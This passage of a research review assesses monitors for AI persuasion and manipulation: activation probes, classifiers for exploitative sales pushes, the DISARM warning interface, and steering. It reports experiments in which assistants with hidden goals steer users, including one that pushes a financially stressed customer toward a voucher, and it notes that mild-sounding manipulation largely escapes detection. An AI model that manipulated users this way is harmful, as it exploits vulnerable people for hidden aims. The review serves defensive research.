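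The pattern suggests that the probe mainly detects the listener's answer. Deleting "No" or "Not" from a listener's refusal strongly affected the score, and the probe correctly classified 91% of listeners' individual replies in DailyPersuasion. This is useful for finding where listeners decide in a large collection of transcripts. But a monitor has to judge what the model writes, preferably before anyone reads it, and this probe would probably give a weak pitch that the listener accepted a higher score than a strong one that the listener rejected.

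The probe also registered friendliness as persuasion. In one human conversation, the score dropped sharply when the listener refused, saying "I just can't see doing that". It rose again over the last two turns, when the two people wished each other a good day, even though the listener had not changed their mind.

Both collections contained too few failed attempts at persuasion, so the researchers had GPT-4.1 write more. As a result, some of the failed conversations in the PersuasionForGood test came from a language model, while all the successful ones came from people. GPT-4.1 may have written plainer refusals than people do, which would make the test easier.

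### Strategy labels and cost

The results for strategy are weaker still, because GPT-4 and a human annotator often disagreed about which strategy a persuader was using (kappa of only 0.33). If the three strategies were equally common, that kappa would mean the two annotators chose the same label about 55% of the time, compared with 33% by guessing. Labels for whether the persuasion succeeded were more reliable, with a kappa of 0.80 in a check of 50 DailyPersuasion conversations.

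Jaipersaud and colleagues lacked reliable labels for strategy, so they compared the mix of strategies that the probe predicted across all conversations at each turn with the mix that GPT-4.1-Nano predicted. At most turns, the probe's mix was closer to GPT-4.1-Nano's than a prompted Llama's was. However, a probe can match the average mix while misclassifying every conversation. If half of the persuaders appealed to emotion and half to credibility, a probe that swapped the two labels would still match perfectly. Agreement with GPT-4.1-Nano might also partly reflect the probe's training on text from a related model, GPT-4o.

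The probe predicted extraversion slightly better than the alternatives did, but it was worse at predicting conscientiousness and agreeableness, so no method was best for all the personality traits.

The probes ran much faster than prompting, but the timings exclude the time needed to compute the activations. A probe that monitors the model doing the writing can use activations the model has already produced. In this study, however, Llama read conversations written by people or other models, so it would first have to process the text. A probe would still save computation in turn-by-turn analysis, because one pass through a conversation produces activations for every turn, whereas prompting needs a separate query for each.

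Because Llama wrote none of the dialogues, the study supports the second and third premises only for text that a model reads. It doesn't show whether a model's activations reveal that the model is about to write something persuasive. The study also didn't compare its results with those of a text classifier trained on the same examples, and such classifiers nearly matched probes in Raghav and Gao's tests.

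### Persuasion without manipulation, and the reverse

An honest argument can be persuasive without being manipulative. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem et al., 2026) defines manipulation as hidden influence that exploits a person's vulnerabilities, and tests whether detecting it also predicts its effect. In the experiment, 1,035 people asked GPT-4o for advice on everyday questions, such as whether to start investing. In some conditions, GPT-4o had a hidden aim, either harmful or beneficial. Participants rated a related belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The researchers then scored the transcripts using prompts from earlier work on manipulation and persuasion. The best predictor, a general rating of persuasiveness, had a correlation of only 0.14 with the size of the belief change. The other eight scores, which included detectors of manipulative tactics,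 had correlations between −0.05 and 0.04.

Language models did better when asked to predict the participant's new rating directly, with correlations of 0.38–0.46 between predicted and actual change. Giving the models the participant's personality and background did not consistently improve their predictions. Persuasion may still depend heavily on the reader in ways that a short profile doesn't capture.

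Because the correlations are near zero, a warning about tactics is a poor guide to how far a particular reader's belief has moved. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* similarly found that how often a model tries to manipulate does not reliably predict how well it succeeds. The detectors may still find manipulation, since a manipulative reply can leave a reader's belief unchanged. The correlations may also be low because each conversation had only one reader, whose ratings might vary from moment to moment anyway, and because the measure ignored the direction of change, so a reader who moved away from the model's aim counted the same as one who adopted it.

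### Detecting the exploitation of a weakness

A monitor could instead look for attempts to manipulate, whether or not they succeed. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied customer-service assistants secretly instructed to promote an option that the model would not otherwise recommend. In their example, a customer who says money is extremely tight asks whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. The assistant recommends the voucher, "considering how tight things are right now". The researchers call a reply an exploitative push if it steers the customer towards the company's option and uses the customer's situation as a reason or as pressure.

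One study collected 619,600 replies from 15 models and trained text classifiers to distinguish exploitative pushes from other sales talk. The best classifier was right 79% of the time when given only the reply and 83% when also given the customer's message, compared with 50% for guessing. Classifiers based on word counts were right about 64% of the time, and language models without special training at most 62%. Exploitation can therefore be detected from the text to some extent, but individual words give little indication of it.

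The same reply, in the same tone, can be manipulative towards one customer but not another, so tone is not enough to detect manipulation. In a further test, the researchers kept each reply the same but replaced the customer's statement with its opposite, such as "Money is not an issue for me right now." This changed whether 4,226 of the replies counted as exploitative. The classifier that saw both messages classified 96% of these cases correctly, while one that saw only the reply could do no better than chance. A probe on the model's activations could in principle use the customer's statement, but training it only to measure assertiveness would not reward doing so.

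Manipulation can also sound mild. When the secret instructions told the models to write like neutral advisers, one reply read as a balanced comparison of costs but ended by offering financing to a customer short of money. The classifiers still distinguished exploitative pushes from other pushes with an AUROC of about 0.9, but their AUROC for telling whether a push came from a company's hidden goal fell to 0.53–0.61, close to guessing. When one type of vulnerability was left out of training, their AUROC for detecting exploitation of that type fell from 0.84 to 0.73.

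These figures may be optimistic, because two LLM judges supplied the labels and the tests used only replies the judges agreed on. Jiang and colleagues also did not measure whether customers would have followed the advice. They cite an experiment by Sabour and colleagues in which advisers with a hidden objective raised the odds of people choosing the worse option five- to eightfold. Participants still rated those advisers as helpful.

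### Showing users the tactics

A developer could explain a manipulative reply to the user instead of blocking or changing it. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) tested a chat interface for this, DISARM, in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*. After the model's third reply, the interface warns the user that the chatbot could be manipulative. Tags under later replies identify emotional, cognitive or social pressure. When the user clicks on a reply, DISARM highlights the relevant phrase, names the tactic, and explains how it might influence the user and which hidden aim it might serve.

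In the experiment, 488 people sought advice from a model that was secretly trying to move them towards a harmful belief. Their agreement with that belief rose by 15.3 points out of 100 with an ordinary interface and by 3.3 points with DISARM, a reduction of 78%. DISARM users also trusted the model's intentions less, rating them 3.5 out of 7 compared with 5.0. However, users did not resist in about 40% of their messages, and they challenged the model's motives in fewer than 5%.

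In DISARM, the model first planned which tactic and hidden aim to use. The interface then displayed warnings alongside the text based on that plan, rather than detecting manipulation from the text itself. Smith and colleagues had tried using a language model to classify the replies, but its agreement with two human annotators was almost nil (kappa 0.01–0.11). The annotators agreed only moderately with each other (0.35–0.49). The experiment therefore shows what nearly ideal labels might achieve, and a real detector would make many more mistakes.

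The initial notice may also account for much of the effect, since the study did not test a general warning without the tags and explanations. People who have just learned that a chatbot may be manipulating them might underreport how much their beliefs changed. The study did not include an honest model, so it is unclear how much false alarms would reduce people's willingness to accept good advice.

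If the developer has access to the activations, a probe could supply the labels instead of the model's plan. The probe would need training examples with reliable labels, which are hard to get when people disagree about the tactics.

### Steering against persuasion

A search found no experiments that steered a model's persuasiveness or manipulativeness and measured the effect on readers. The closest experiment was in *From Passive to Persuasive* (2025), which steered models as they negotiated with each other. Steering both sides changed how often the buyer expressed thanks, apologised or made requests indirectly, but these are changes in wording rather than in anyone's beliefs. Diallo and colleagues used human readers but asked them about emotion. Bas and Novak included manipulation among their 50 steered behaviours, but a language model scored the replies.

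Steering may not reduce manipulation without also reducing useful persuasion. A vector computed from persuasive and unpersuasive texts might largely track how much information they contain. Steering against it would then make replies less informative, which could reduce their influence without making them more honest. A vector for a particular tactic might work better, but Sofroniew and colleagues found that steering against flattery can make a model needlessly harsh.

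Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues limited the length and speed of replies. This requires no access to activations, so it would be a natural benchmark for steering, but it would not stop a short reply from exploiting someone's money worries.

A convincing test of steering would randomly assign people to read steered replies, unsteered replies or replies written under an instruction not to manipulate. It would measure their beliefs before and after reading, and count the claims in each reply so that a loss of information is not mistaken for a reduction in manipulation. It would also need to include cases where the model is right and the reader is wrong, because making the model less persuasive does not help the reader then.
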